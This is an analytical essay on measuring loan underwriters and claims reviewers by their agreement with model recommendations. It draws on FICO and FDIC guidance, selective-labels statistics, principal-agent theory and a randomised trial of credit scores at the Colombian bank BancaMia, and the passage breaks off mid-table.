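# Measuring staff decisions against algorithmic recommendations: effects on judgement, disagreement and accountability in lending and insurance

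## How staff come to be scored against a model

A loan underwriter decides whether a lender should grant a loan, how large it should be and on what terms. At lenders that use credit scoring, the underwriter receives each application with a recommendation, which is an action, score or number that a statistical model has produced from the applicant's credit record and the details on the form. Suppose the model recommends "decline". The underwriter reads the file, perhaps telephones the applicant's employer, and decides. At the end of the quarter, a manager receives a report showing the percentage of each underwriter's decisions that matched the model's recommendations, and uses that percentage in appraisals.

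The percentage is an agreement measure, a performance measure that scores staff by how closely their decisions match a model's recommendations. An outcome measure instead scores decisions by what happened afterwards, such as whether a borrower defaulted or a patient recovered. The choice of measure determines the standard of correctness, which is what a decision is compared with to judge whether it was right. Under an agreement measure, that standard is the model's recommendation rather than a later event.

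An employer who keeps a person in the process presumably wants something from that person that the model lacks. The underwriter may have private information, meaning facts about the case that the model never received, and has discretion, the authority to depart from the model's recommendation. Scoring staff on agreement discourages them from using that discretion. This can do harm, but it can also help, because people often override good recommendations with worse decisions. Scoring on agreement also makes it harder to say who is accountable for a refused loan or a denied claim when the person who signed it was under pressure to agree.

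### The main agreement measures

The simplest agreement measure is the override rate, the share of a model's recommendations that staff override by deciding differently. Lenders count overrides separately on either side of the cut-off score, below which they do not extend credit. *Model Management Best Practices*, guidance from the credit-score vendor FICO, uses "high-side override" for turning down an applicant who scored above the cut-off and "low-side override" for approving one who scored below it. FICO advises lenders to find out why an underwriter overrides frequently, and says that the underwriter may misunderstand scores or the model may be deteriorating. The override rate becomes an agreement measure when the employer stops asking for reasons and marks the underwriter down for the number of overrides.

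Some models recommend a number, such as 17 days of care after a hospital stay. Staff can't be expected to match it exactly, so the employer sets a permitted distance. At 10%, anything from 15.3 to 18.7 days counts as agreement. It matters whether the limit applies to every case or to the average over a caseload. With an average, a reviewer can give one patient eight extra days if other patients' stays fall short by nearly as much, so each patient's care depends on the others'. The insurance contractor naviHealth set an overall target of 1%, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI* entry on reporting by the health news outlet STAT.

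An employer can also build agreement into quality review. A reviewer draws a sample of closed files and passes those in which the decision was the recommended one; the share that pass is the match rate. The sampling method comes from ordinary quality assurance. Michael LaCour-Little of Wells Fargo Home Mortgage described it in the San Francisco Fed's *Overrides and Second-Review Process* (2003), a collection of statements on mortgage scoring: test a sample of transactions, work out the defect rate, report it to management, then train, coach or, for repeated violations, punish. His defects were breaches of the lender's policies and procedures, and an override could comply with those perfectly well. A match rate keeps the machinery and changes what counts as a defect. (Both FICO and LaCour-Little describe monitoring here, not a numerical target that staff must hit.)

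Explicit written definitions of such measures exist in American pretrial services, where agencies assess people awaiting trial and advise courts on whether to release them. The US National Institute of Corrections' *Measuring What Matters* (2011) proposed a "recommendation rate", which shows how often an agency follows its own risk assessment when it advises release or detention, and suggested the percentage of overrides as one way to count it. It also proposed a "concurrence rate", the ratio of defendants whose supervision level or detention status corresponds to their assessed risk. In the document's grid of assessed risk against actual result, only exact matches are marked. The arithmetic is the same as in an underwriter's appraisal, but the parallel is loose because these measures score whole agencies, and the courts whose decisions enter the concurrence rate do not work for the agency.

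### Why employers count agreement

Outcome measures exist in lending. In the same San Francisco Fed collection, Chris Aldridge of Fifth Third Bank described business goals that held management to targets for loan defaults as well as volume. Jansen, Shams and Nguyen also used an outcome measure in *Rise of the Machines*, which compared human underwriters with a machine underwriter by the median profit on their loans and excluded anyone with fewer than 50 loans.

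If a manager ranked underwriters by their default rates on batches of 50 loans, the ranking would mostly reflect luck. An underwriter whose loans default 10% of the time in the long run will usually have between one and nine defaults in a batch that size through chance alone, a measured rate of 2% to 18%.

Outcomes also arrive late. According to the March 2007 chapter on scoring in the credit card lending examination manual of the FDIC (2024), the US agency that insures bank deposits, lenders commonly treat an account as bad once payment is 90 days overdue, and the time needed to gather enough good and bad accounts to judge a model varies with the product and the customers. The delay is a bigger problem when judging one underwriter, who has far fewer accounts. Pretrial agencies faced the same problem. *Measuring for Results in Pretrial Services* (Kunkel and White, 2014), a set of measures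 for Virginia, recommended reporting mostly on cases that closed in a given quarter, because regular reporting could not wait for every defendant admitted in that quarter to leave supervision.

Staff agreement with a model can be measured on the day of the decision. The model's recommendation and the staff member's decision are recorded in the same database for every case, including refusals, so a clerk can compare them.

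Consistency is a better reason than low cost for scoring staff against a model. If two applicants with the same record get different answers because they had different underwriters, at least one of them has a grievance, and in lending it may be a legal one. The Federal Reserve committee that commissioned the 2003 statements warned that inconsistent overrides could amount to unlawful discrimination. One contributor, Dan Immergluck, cited the Deposit Guaranty case, which concerned a lender that favoured non-minority applicants in its overrides. Bank examiners also expect caution with overrides because a lender that overrides constantly can no longer tell how well its scoring works. These concerns are real, though measuring agreement with the model is a crude way to address them.

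### Results that nobody sees

Delay and luck would matter less to a patient employer with plenty of data. A harder problem is that many outcomes never appear, because the decision determines whether anyone sees a result. Statisticians call this selective labels, after *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues. The paper uses the example of bail, where a judge learns whether a defendant fails to return to court only after releasing the defendant.

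In lending, the possibilities are these.

| Model recommends | Underwriter decides | What the lender learns |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | Whether the borrower repays |
| Decline | Approve (low-side override) | Whether the borrower repays |
| Approve | Decline (high-side override) | Nothing |
| Decline | Decline | Nothing |

Even the upper half of the table slightly overstates what the lender can observe. A lender can see whether an applicant defaults only if it approves the applicant and the applicant accepts the terms (*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, 2022).

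As a graduate student, D'Amour consulted for a company that made very small loans, and wanted to compare a model with the company's loan officers on past applications (D'Amour, 2025, *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*). If an officer had approved a loan and the model predicted default, the repayment data showed whether the officer or the model was right. But there was no repayment data for applications that the officer had refused and the model would have approved, because those loans were never made.

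Explaining recent work by Ben-Michael and colleagues, he gives a formula for how much this ignorance costs. With no further assumptions, and with data from a single group of officers, the comparison between officers and model can be pinned down only to a range of width

(1 + ℓ) × Pr(officer refuses and model would approve),

where ℓ is the cost of refusing someone who would have repaid, relative to the cost of lending to someone who defaults. Suppose the two errors cost the same, so that ℓ = 1, and officers refuse 100 of 1,000 applicants whom the model would have approved. If all 100 would have defaulted, the officers were right 100 times and the model wrong 100 times. If all 100 would have repaid, the reverse holds. The difference in accuracy between officers and model could therefore lie anywhere in a range 20 percentage points wide. Cases that both refuse drop out of the comparison, since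 there both are right or both are wrong.

Lenders cannot observe how refused applicants would have performed, so modellers make assumptions about it and sort those applicants into good and bad accounts, which the FDIC calls reject inferencing. The FDIC manual regards the alternative, lending to people the bank would otherwise refuse just to improve the model, as prohibitively expensive. FICO suggests that lenders with many high-side overrides approve a few of those applicants and track the results. Statistical corrections work best when the record contains everything the decision-maker saw, but the main reason to let a person override a model is that they may have information it lacks. That information also makes the overrides hard to assess. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that unrecorded information compounds the problem, and in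 that case it offers only partial answers for particular ways of counting losses.

This shows that a naive outcome measure has its own bias, but not that employers should prefer agreement measures. If a lender scores an underwriter on defaults among approved loans, the underwriter can improve the score by refusing anyone doubtful, and no refusal will appear in the data as a mistake. D'Amour observes that the visible errors (loans that go bad) mostly hurt the lender, while the invisible ones (refusals of people who would have repaid) mostly hurt the applicant. Similarly, when an insurer stops paying for a nursing-home stay on day 17 and the patient goes home, nobody finds out how the patient would have fared with another week.

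### From prediction to standard of correctness

A credit model begins as a forecast that people check against events. According to the FDIC manual, the modeller takes a sample of past cases, normally at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad accounts and about 750 rejected applicants, and looks for characteristics that separate good from bad. On its own, the resulting score usually does little more than rank applicants by risk. It becomes a recommendation only when management chooses a cut-off, weighing the revenue from extra approvals against the losses they bring.

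Suppose management sets the cut-off at a 10% predicted risk of default. An applicant with a predicted risk of 12% gets a recommendation of "decline". If the model is well calibrated, 88 of every 100 such applicants would repay. Declining them may be sound policy, given what a default costs, but the recommendation does not mean that this applicant will default.

The quality report records only the underwriter's decision and the model's recommendation. If one is "decline" and the other is "approve", it counts a mismatch. Labelling that mismatch an error changes the standard of correctness, because the lender is then judging the underwriter by agreement with the model, while still judging the model by whether borrowers repay. Often nobody has decided to make this change, and the mismatch count is used because someone needed a monthly figure and it was available.

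A bank that cannot wait for outcomes to test a model may compare the model's output with a benchmark from other data or another method. The FDIC manual for bank examiners warns that a difference does not necessarily mean the model is wrong, because the benchmark is only "an alternative prediction". An underwriter's disagreement with a model deserves at least the same caution. Stanley Longhofer of Wichita State University went further in the San Francisco Fed collection. He called the word "override" a misnomer in mortgage lending because a scoring model is not designed to give a definitive decision. It sorts applications into yes, no and maybe, and the underwriter decides the maybes. On his account, a good deal of the disagreement in this middle group is part of the work the lender pays underwriters to do.

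The pretrial documents differ on whether concurrence counts as a result. The National Institute of Corrections listed its concurrence rate among outcome measures, next to the share of defendants who appeared in court and the share who faced no new charge. The same document acknowledges that courts weigh matters such as the strength of the evidence, which most risk models leave out, so a court could depart from the assessed risk for a good reason and still lower the measured outcome. Virginia's working group started from that document, and Kunkel and White moved concurrence to a separate list of process measures. *Measuring What Matters*, a set of slides on the same measures from the National Association of Pretrial Services Agencies (NAPSA), also keeps concurrence apart from the results. The later classification is right, because concurrence measures what an agency does and not whether it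 did any good.

A single override is weak evidence about the person who made it. Suppose a model recommends declining an applicant because of missed payments two years ago, and the underwriter approves the loan. The underwriter may know that the applicant missed the payments during a documented illness and has since recovered, which Longhofer gives as an example of something a model cannot take into account. The model may instead have a recurring fault. LaCour-Little wrote that overrides tend to be most frequent when a score omits important risk factors, and that a high override rate may mean the score needs rebuilding. Or the underwriter may simply have liked the applicant. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022), a study of bail judges, adds that a decision-maker can accept the model's estimate of risk but override its recommendation because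 she would set a different risk threshold. Whether the loan is repaid hardly helps to explain a single override, since a borrower with a 12% risk of default will probably repay whichever explanation is true.

### A worked example

The explanations can be told apart over many cases if someone knows the right answers. For example, three members of staff might each handle the same 1,000 cases, of which the model gets 850 right.

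| | Overrides | Overrides that were right | Agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | – | 100% | 85% |
| B | 100 | 70 | 90% | 89% |
| C | 100 | 30 | 90% | 81% |

B corrects 70 of the model's errors and overrides 30 of its correct answers, which leaves 850 + 70 − 30 = 890 correct decisions. C corrects 30 errors and overrides 70 correct answers, which leaves 810. An employer who looks only at agreement ranks A first and cannot tell B from C, although B made 80 more correct decisions than C. A fourth person who caught all 150 of the model's errors and made none of their own would have perfect accuracy but the lowest agreement in the office, at 85%.

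C has some ability to spot the model's errors. The model is wrong in 15% of cases, so about 15 of 100 random overrides would be right, and 30 of C's 100 were right. That isn't enough to improve on the model, because with two possible answers, more than half of the overrides would have to be right.

The example also shows that an agreement target's benefit to an employer depends on the mix of staff. Suppose the employer demands 95% agreement, so that B and C must each give up 50 overrides, chosen at random. B's total falls from 890 to 870 and C's rises from 810 to 830. The average does not change if there are equal numbers of Bs and Cs, but it rises by 16 if there are nine Cs to every B. Among the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied in a large mid-Atlantic city, 90% did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it and 10% did better. The two groups overrode at similar rates,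 at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. Most of the judges therefore resembled C, and an override count would not have distinguished them from those who resembled B. How far this proportion applies to underwriters or claims staff is an open question.

One assumption in the example is that there are only two possible answers, so an override must be right whenever the model is wrong. This does not hold when the answer is a number. If the model recommends 17 days for a patient who needs 20, a reviewer who changes it to 25 replaces an error of three days with an error of five.

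It also treats all errors as equally costly, which they rarely are in lending. Suppose a default costs five times as much as losing a good customer. The ranking can then reverse without any change to the figures in the table. If all of B's overrides turn "decline" into "approve", the 70 good ones gain 70 units and the 30 bad ones lose 150, so B does worse than A. If all of C's turn "approve" into "decline", the 30 good ones save 150 units and the 70 bad ones lose 70, so C does better than A.

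### Following a recommendation for different reasons

A's perfect agreement has several possible explanations, and they call for different responses from an employer.

A may be relying on the model rationally, in which case A's high agreement is good work. Someone whose overrides would turn out like C's makes better decisions by following the recommendation. Such a person can see this without a bonus or threat if they honestly estimate how often their disagreements with the model are right.

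Deference means following a recommendation that one would reject after weighing one's own evidence together with the model's. B defers, for example, by clicking "decline" because the month's override count is already high, despite having a file that shows the illness and the recovery and being confident that the applicant will repay. Pressure to defer can also arise without a score. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) describes judges and doctors who face extra personal consequences, such as an audit or a public backlash, when they go against a recommendation and turn out to be wrong. They therefore follow the recommendation even when their private information points the other way. An agreement measure is harsher in one respect, because it counts every override against staff, including the ones that turn out right.

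Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, whether or not anyone rewards agreement. It looks the same from outside as deference, but a deferring underwriter has read the file and suppressed a conclusion that an underwriter with automation bias never reached. Incentives may also strengthen the bias, since underwriters have little reason to look for grounds to disagree if disagreeing costs them money.

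The opposite failing, reluctance to use algorithms at all, gives employers their best argument for pushing staff towards the model. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) lists some known causes: hiring managers overrule recommendations out of personal bias, and radiologists gain little from a model's predictions because they are overconfident and count overlapping evidence twice. Another cause is worry about appearances. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers sorted items into categories with an AI recommendation available, and some knew that a human-resources specialist would see whether they had used it. Those workers followed the recommendation 4.3 percentage points less often than the control group, whose rate was 30.5%, and their accuracy was 2.7 points lower, even though the specialist could also see their accuracy. Being watched therefore does not by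 itself make people defer to a model. Their response depends on what they think the observer wants, and an employer that scores them on agreement shows that it wants them to follow the model.

To find out whether a high agreement rate reflects incentive-driven deference, automation bias or rational reliance, an employer would have to change something and watch the effect. If the employer stopped scoring agreement for half the staff, incentive-driven deference should fall in that half, while the other two should stay about the same. Giving staff files with a known model error would then help show who checks the model's recommendations.

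## Theory: how a penalty for disagreement changes decisions

Economists treat the pressure to agree as a penalty that a person weighs alongside the usual consequences of a mistake. They can then work out which overrides disappear as the pressure grows, and whether the employer is worse off without them.

### Two thresholds instead of one

McLaughlin and Spiess set up a choice between a safe act and a risky one. In lending, approving is the risky act. The lender loses c_I when an underwriter refuses someone who would have repaid, and c_II when a borrower defaults. Let c_I = 1 and c_II = 3, so that one default costs as much as three lost good customers. If an applicant's probability of default is p, approving costs 3p on average and refusing costs 1 − p. The two are equal at

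p = c_I / (c_I + c_II) = 1/4,

so an underwriter who wants what the lender wants approves applicants up to a default risk of 25% and refuses the rest.

Here p is the underwriter's own estimate after she has read the file and seen the recommendation. A sensible underwriter raises her estimate when she sees "decline", because the recommendation carries information, and this improves her decisions. McLaughlin and Spiess then add a second effect. If she approves against "decline" and the borrower defaults, she suffers an extra personal loss, Δ_II. If she refuses against "approve" and the applicant would have repaid, she suffers an extra loss, Δ_I. She now approves up to a different risk in each case:

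- after "decline", up to c_I / (c_I + c_II + Δ_II)
- after "approve", up to (c_I + Δ_I) / (c_I + c_II + Δ_I)

With Δ_II = 2, the first threshold falls from 1/4 to 1/6, and with Δ_I = 2, the second rises from 1/4 to 1/2. She can therefore reach different decisions on two applicants she considers equally risky if the model's recommendations for them differ.

Suppose the recommendation is "decline", but the file documents an illness that explains the missed payments, and the underwriter estimates the risk of default at 20%. Approving would cost the lender 0.6 on average and refusing would cost 0.8, so the lender would be better off approving. But the penalty for disagreement raises the underwriter's own cost of a default from 3 to 5. Approving would cost her 1.0 on average and refusing 0.8, so she refuses. Now suppose the recommendation is "approve", but a call to the applicant's employer has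 raised her estimate to 40%. Approving would cost the lender 1.2 and refusing only 0.6. The penalty raises her cost of a mistaken refusal from 1 to 3, so refusing would cost her 1.8 and approving 1.2, and she approves.

In both cases her private information was strong enough to change the decision under the lender's threshold but not under her own. Stronger evidence would still have changed her decision. If the illness had lowered her estimate to 5%, for example, she would have approved despite the penalty. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that as the penalties grow without limit, people override only when they are sure. There would then be few overrides in lending, because an underwriter can rarely be sure that someone will keep up payments for years. The lender also learns less from each decision, since a refusal looks the same in the records whether her estimate was 20% or 60%.

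McLaughlin and Spiess also derive the extra losses from loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more keenly than an equal gain. They assume that people compare their results with what the recommended action would have brought. If losses weigh twice as much as gains, Δ_I equals c_I and Δ_II equals c_II. With the costs used here, the thresholds become 2/5 after "approve" and 1/7 after "decline". On this account, some of the distortion would remain even if an employer stopped measuring agreement.

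Losses from audits or blame tend to fall on the risky decision because mistaken refusals stay hidden, as McLaughlin and Spiess observe of hiring. In lending, Δ_I should therefore be close to zero, and a penalty that depends on being proved wrong pushes underwriters towards refusal.

### A charge on every override

An agreement measure doesn't wait for anyone to be proved wrong. McLaughlin and Spiess cover this case in an extension, where a person pays a fixed cost for any departure from the recommendation. Call it d, and let it be the same in both directions. Approving against "decline" now costs 3p + d, while refusing still costs 1 − p. The underwriter therefore

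- approves against "decline" only if p ≤ (c_I − d) / (c_I + c_II)
- refuses against "approve" only if p > (c_I + d) / (c_I + c_II)

At d = 0.5 the thresholds are 1/8 and 3/8. At d = 1 they are 0 and 1/2, so approvals against "decline" stop. Even an underwriter who is certain that the applicant will repay gains nothing by approving, because the charge for the override equals the loss of 1 from turning away a good customer. At any higher charge she turns away a borrower she knows to be good. McLaughlin and Spiess consider this less realistic for the judges and doctors they had in mind, but say that the extension fits a designer who penalises deviation whatever the outcome. An employer that counts overrides imposes such a penalty.

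Refusals against "approve" continue until d reaches 3, the cost of a default. An equal penalty on both kinds of override therefore eliminates approvals against "decline" long before it eliminates refusals against "approve". A lender might introduce an agreement measure without intending to tighten credit and find that staff no longer reconsider applicants with a "decline" recommendation.

The size of d depends on the underwriter. The thresholds apply to an underwriter who gives the lender's losses full weight. One on a fixed salary may give them only a little, and a mild criticism in her appraisal could then matter more to her than the loss of a good customer.

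McLaughlin and Spiess use a simple example in which the cost of this to the lender can be calculated. The underwriter and the model each have one piece of information, a number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The two numbers are independent, and the applicant defaults if they add up to 1 or more. The model recommends "decline" when its number is above 1/2. With c_I = 1 and c_II = 3, the results are as follows.

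| | Override rate | Lender's average loss per applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Underwriter with no recommendation | – | 0.375 |
| Recommendation, no penalty | 25% | 0.188 |
| Penalty for wrong overrides (Δ_I = Δ_II = 2) | 16.7% | 0.222 |
| Charge on every override (d = 1) | 12.5% | 0.250 |
| Charge high enough to end overrides (d = 3) | 0% | 0.500 |

The model's advice halves the lender's loss when the underwriter can weigh it freely. Moderate penalties for overriding reverse only part of this gain, because the underwriter first gives up the overrides she is least sure of. If she stops overriding entirely, the lender does worse than it would without the model. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that this can happen in general when penalties are heavy and the person has much more information than the model.

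Two features of the example make full agreement look bad. First, it assumes that the underwriter's information is as good as the model's, which may overstate what underwriters know if they see little beyond the application form. Second, the model recommends "approve" up to a predicted risk of 50%, which is the best cut-off when a well-informed person will weigh the advice. A model that decided alone should stop at 25%, and would then lose 0.375 per applicant, the same as the underwriter alone. McLaughlin and Spiess stress that the best advice and the best decision are different things. A lender that makes agreement a target without moving the cut-off is enforcing recommendations that were designed only as advice.

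### Leaving some cases without a recommendation

If one recommendation distorts decisions more than the other, the designer can make the model give it less often. In the example, a penalty on wrong approvals makes "decline" the distorting recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess show that the model should then recommend "approve" for some applicants it would otherwise have recommended declining.

Their other remedy is to withhold the recommendation when the model is least certain, an idea they take from a sepsis-prediction algorithm that can return "I don't know". With no recommendation to override, the underwriter faces no penalty and goes back to the lender's threshold of 25%. She also learns from the missing recommendation that the model found the applicant neither clearly good nor clearly bad.

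Suppose the lender in the example withholds recommendations for the middle third of applicants, and the penalty is still high enough to stop the underwriter from overriding recommendations for the rest. The average loss falls from 0.500 to 0.264. The agreement rate stays at 100%, although the underwriter now uses her own judgement in a third of cases.

McLaughlin and Spiess prove that if the model has the option to make no recommendation, some policy exists under which the person and model together do at least as well as the better of the two alone. The proof assumes that there is no penalty for decisions made without a recommendation. That assumption would fail if managers started asking why an underwriter approved so many applicants for whom the model made no recommendation.

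Many lenders show staff a risk score rather than a plain "approve" or "decline", and staff infer the recommendation from it. If staff had no fear of contradicting the score, hiding it near the cut-off would only do harm, because they would have less information. When they do have that fear, hiding a narrow band of scores around the cut-off can improve decisions, because underwriters regain discretion in the cases where the score is least informative.

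### Scoring people against an imperfect estimate

McLaughlin and Spiess take the penalty as given. An older theory, from Prendergast, explains why an employer might introduce one while knowing that the standard of correctness is flawed. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) showed that workers have an incentive to conform to their superiors' opinions when those superiors evaluate them subjectively, and that this incentive arises because the firm needs to make people work.

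Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* describes a boss who needs to estimate some number. An employee can investigate and form an estimate, which is more accurate the harder he works. The boss has a rougher estimate of her own. If nobody will ever learn more about the true number, she can reward him only for coming close to her estimate.

Rewarding an employee for matching his boss's estimate encourages effort up to a point, because an accurate estimate will usually land closer to hers than a careless one. But an employee with some idea of what the boss thinks can get closer still by moving his answer towards hers, which loses her some of the information she was paying for. Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay altogether, accepting less effort in return for honest reports.

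The condition that nobody learns the truth often holds in lending and insurance, as the problem of selective outcomes shows. The boss's scheme also relied on her employee being uncertain about her estimate, and an agreement measure removes that uncertainty when staff see the recommendation first. Suppose a claims reviewer thinks a patient needs 20 days of care and the model recommends 17. If she must enter her figure before seeing the recommendation, careful assessment is her best way of coming close to it. If 17 is already on the screen, she can type 17 without opening the file. Scoring agreement after staff have seen the recommendation therefore rewards copying, whereas scoring figures they entered beforehand would reward at least some work.

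Prendergast also predicts that conformity makes centralised decisions more likely. An employer has little reason to keep paying reviewers who only repeat the model's figures.

### The part of the job that nobody measures

An underwriter does more than make decisions, with other tasks such as telephoning employers and noticing when a document looks wrong. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines what happens when an employer can measure only part of a job. Its main example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and clear writing.

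In their model, a worker divides attention among several tasks and cares only about the total amount of work, so a bonus for one task pulls attention away from the others. One example is a building contractor hired by a homeowner who can measure punctuality but not care over details. They prove that a fixed wage is the best contract if the job is worthless without that care and the contractor will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, would make an hour spent on punctuality pay better than an hour spent on details.

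That result applies only partly to a lender with a good model. An underwriter who follows every recommendation without opening a file still makes decisions of some value, even without the unmeasured part of the job. A more general finding does apply, which is that the case for rewarding a task the employer can measure weakens as the tasks competing for a worker's attention become harder to measure. Agreement is an extreme instance, because matching a recommendation takes hardly any attention. An underwriter scored on agreement can therefore simply do less, whereas a teacher under pressure from tests at least spends the time teaching arithmetic.

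Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should group easily measured tasks into one job with strong incentives and put the rest into another with weaker ones. A lender could have some staff process the clear cases, where consistency matters most, and score them on consistency. Others would handle the doubtful applications on a fixed salary, so they would face less pressure to follow the algorithm in the cases where private information is most likely to matter.

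### Never finding out who is right

An underwriter may have no way of knowing how often her overrides are right. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, studied a person who supervises a machine through a long series of high-stakes decisions, such as whether to perform a biopsy. She tries to make the best choice in each case and revises her opinion of the machine as results come in. But she sees whether the machine was right only when she decides to act, since there is no result without a biopsy.

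Under some conditions the decision-maker never makes up her mind about the machine, and regularly overrules it without ever ignoring it completely. She may also come to believe, wrongly, that the machine is better than she is. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* attributes both failures to how results become visible, without needing to assume prejudice. *Machines can make better decisions than humans*, a summary from the researchers' business school, ESMT Berlin, concludes that systematic overriding is not necessarily a sign of aversion to algorithms.

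In lending, acting means approving an applicant. An underwriter who has begun to trust the model refuses the applicants it recommends declining, so she never sees the repayments that might have shown her that its recommendations were too strict. In the same way, an overconfident underwriter may never learn that she refuses too many good applicants.

A penalty on overrides changes how much evidence the lender collects, and the effect depends on the direction of the override. When the penalty deters staff from approving applicants the model would decline, the lender gets less repayment data on those applicants. At d = 1 in the earlier calculation it gets none, and unless it makes some test loans, neither it nor its staff can find out whether the model is too strict. A penalty on refusing applicants the model would approve has the opposite effect, because more of them get loans and the lender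 sees how those loans turn out. For learning alone, a lender has a better case for discouraging high-side overrides than low-side ones.

### When staff and employer want different things

The calculations so far assume that the underwriter shares the lender's goals and interprets her own evidence correctly. Much of the case for comparing staff with a model rests on doubts about both assumptions.

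*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A manager with the right to decide but little knowledge of the options will approve whatever her subordinate proposes, even when he has chosen the proposal to suit himself. An informed manager can overrule him. A credit model gives a lender a cheap second assessment of every file, so a loan officer who approves a friend's application, or approves extra loans to raise his volume before a bonus date, can no longer count on his assessment being the only one the lender has.

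It would be natural to conclude that comparison makes people work harder, and a randomised trial at a Colombian bank offers a way to check. Aghion and Tirole's own argument is more mixed. In their set-up, the threat of being overruled reduces a subordinate's initiative, because he has less reason to investigate if his superior may discard what he finds. The employer's expected gain, before the cost of informing itself, is

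E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B,

where B is the profit from the employer's preferred option, E the chance that the employer is informed, e the chance that the subordinate is, and α the share of B that the employer can expect from the subordinate's preferred option.

Suppose that α is 0.7 and that an unsupervised subordinate finds the relevant facts 80% of the time. The employer's expected gain is then 0.56B. If the employer becomes informed in 20% of cases and the subordinate's success rate drops to 50% in response, the expected gain falls to 0.48B, so supervision does harm. If the success rate drops only to 70%, the gain rises to 0.59B. With a more self-interested subordinate, for whom α is 0.3, supervision raises the gain from 0.24B to 0.32B even when his success rate falls to 50%.

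Aghion and Tirole list better performance measurement among the things that raise initiative, but they have in mind pay that depends on profit, which gives a subordinate a reason to look for the profitable option. Their argument supports measuring outcomes, and it supports measuring agreement with the model only so far as agreement tracks profit.

Xu and Dean (2023), in *Decision-aid or Controller?*, consider staff who have different aims or distorted perceptions, and who know nothing that the model does not. One of their examples is a loan manager who underrates high chances of repayment, so that he treats a true 80% as 67%. An algorithm that had learned this habit could report 94%, so that he would act as if the chance were 80%. This steers him without a penalty, but only while he believes the figure. Once he understands what the algorithm is doing and responds strategically, it can convey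 only a range containing the right answer. An open penalty for overrides allows the recommendation to stay truthful, and the lender loses nothing when these staff defer, because they have no private information.

A penalty for disagreement can also improve decisions. McLaughlin and Spiess note that recommendation dependence may help when staff and designer disagree about the costs of mistakes. Suppose an underwriter who wants to make more loans treats a default as costing 1 instead of the lender's 3. Without a penalty, she approves applicants up to a risk of 50%. With Δ_II = 2, her threshold after "decline" becomes 1 / (1 + 1 + 2), or 25%, which is the threshold the lender wants. An anxious colleague who treats a default as costing 9 would refuse everyone with a risk above 10%. With Δ_I = 2, her threshold after "approve" becomes 3/12, also 25%.

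An agreement measure is therefore likely to do more harm than good when staff have a good deal of information that the model lacks, share the lender's aims, and face a penalty for disagreeing that is large compared with the cost of a mistake. It is likely to help when their private information is poor or when they use discretion for their own purposes. It can also help with people like C in the 1,000-case example, who want the right answer but overrate their ability to find it.

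The balance can shift quickly. In McLaughlin and Spiess's example, restricted here to applicants with a "decline" recommendation, some underwriters pursue loan volume while the rest share the lender's aims.

| Penalty for approving against "decline" | Gain per applicant from a volume-chaser | Loss per applicant from a well-aligned colleague | Share of volume-chasers needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
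| Only if the borrower defaults (Δ_II = 2) | 0.063 | 0.007 | 10% |
| Every time (d = 0.5) | 0.063 | 0.016 | 20% |
| Every time (d = 1) | 0 | 0.063 | Never |

The first two penalties correct the volume-chaser equally well, but the one that applies only to bad loans does less than half as much damage to her colleague's decisions. At d = 1 the volume-chaser stops approving any of these applicants, and her excessive refusals cost the lender exactly as much as her excessive approvals did before.

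On these figures, a lender does better by waiting to see which overrides go wrong. It can do this for approvals but not for refusals, so a flat charge is the only penalty available for those.

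## Randomised experiments: effort, deference and the value of discretion

In theory, staff may both work harder and defer more to a model when they know that someone can compare their decisions with its recommendations. A trial that randomly assigns this comparison can help show which happens. None of the trials below rewarded or penalised working underwriters or claims staff for agreeing with a model. The researchers instead varied whether staff expected to see a score, how accurate a recommendation was, or how easily staff could depart from it. The effects of measuring agreement would depend on all three.

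### Credit committees at BancaMia

Paravisini and Schoar (2015), in *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, tested a new credit score at BancaMia, a Colombian bank that makes unsecured loans to small businesses. The average loan in October 2010 was below $1,300. Most applicants have no audited accounts, so loan officers collect the figures themselves. An officer might estimate a restaurant's sales by counting the tables served at lunchtime and multiplying by the average price of a meal. Nobody else at the bank can easily verify the result.

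The officer takes the application to a committee, which also includes the branch manager and one or two credit specialists. The committee can approve or reject the application and change the size and length of the loan, but headquarters sets the interest rate. It can also postpone the decision by sending the officer to get more information or referring the case to a regional manager, whose basic wage is four to eight times a loan officer's.

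Committees had some reason to pass difficult cases to the regional manager, since this saved them effort without reducing their members' bonuses. Those bonuses depended on the number, size and repayment of the branch's loans, and a loan counted the same whether the committee or the manager had approved it.

In 2010 BancaMia hired a consulting firm to build a model that predicted each applicant's probability of default. The model used only information from the application file, including the officer's impressions of how well organised the business was. A committee that saw the score therefore received a useful summary of the file but no new facts about the applicant.

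A research assistant sat in on committee meetings in eight urban branches for four months. As the discussion of each application began, the assistant used a random number generator to assign the application to one of three groups. Committees handled 335 applications in the usual way, without a score. They saw the score before discussing another 563. For the remaining 523, they had to choose an action first, knowing that they would see the score immediately afterwards and could then change their minds.

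Asking committees to decide before seeing the score separates the information in the score from its effect on incentives. If the score helps only by informing people, a committee has little reason to work hard on an answer it can revise later, so its first answers would be careless and it would often change them. If members work harder because they expect their answers to be compared with the score, their first answers should already be better than usual, and committees should keep most of them.

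### More decisions and more time on each

Committees failed to reach a decision on 11% of applications when they had no score. Seeing a score reduced that share by 4.6 percentage points, or more than 40%. The reduction was similar whether committees saw the score at the start or only after giving a first answer.

| | Without a score | Change with a score |
|---|---|---|
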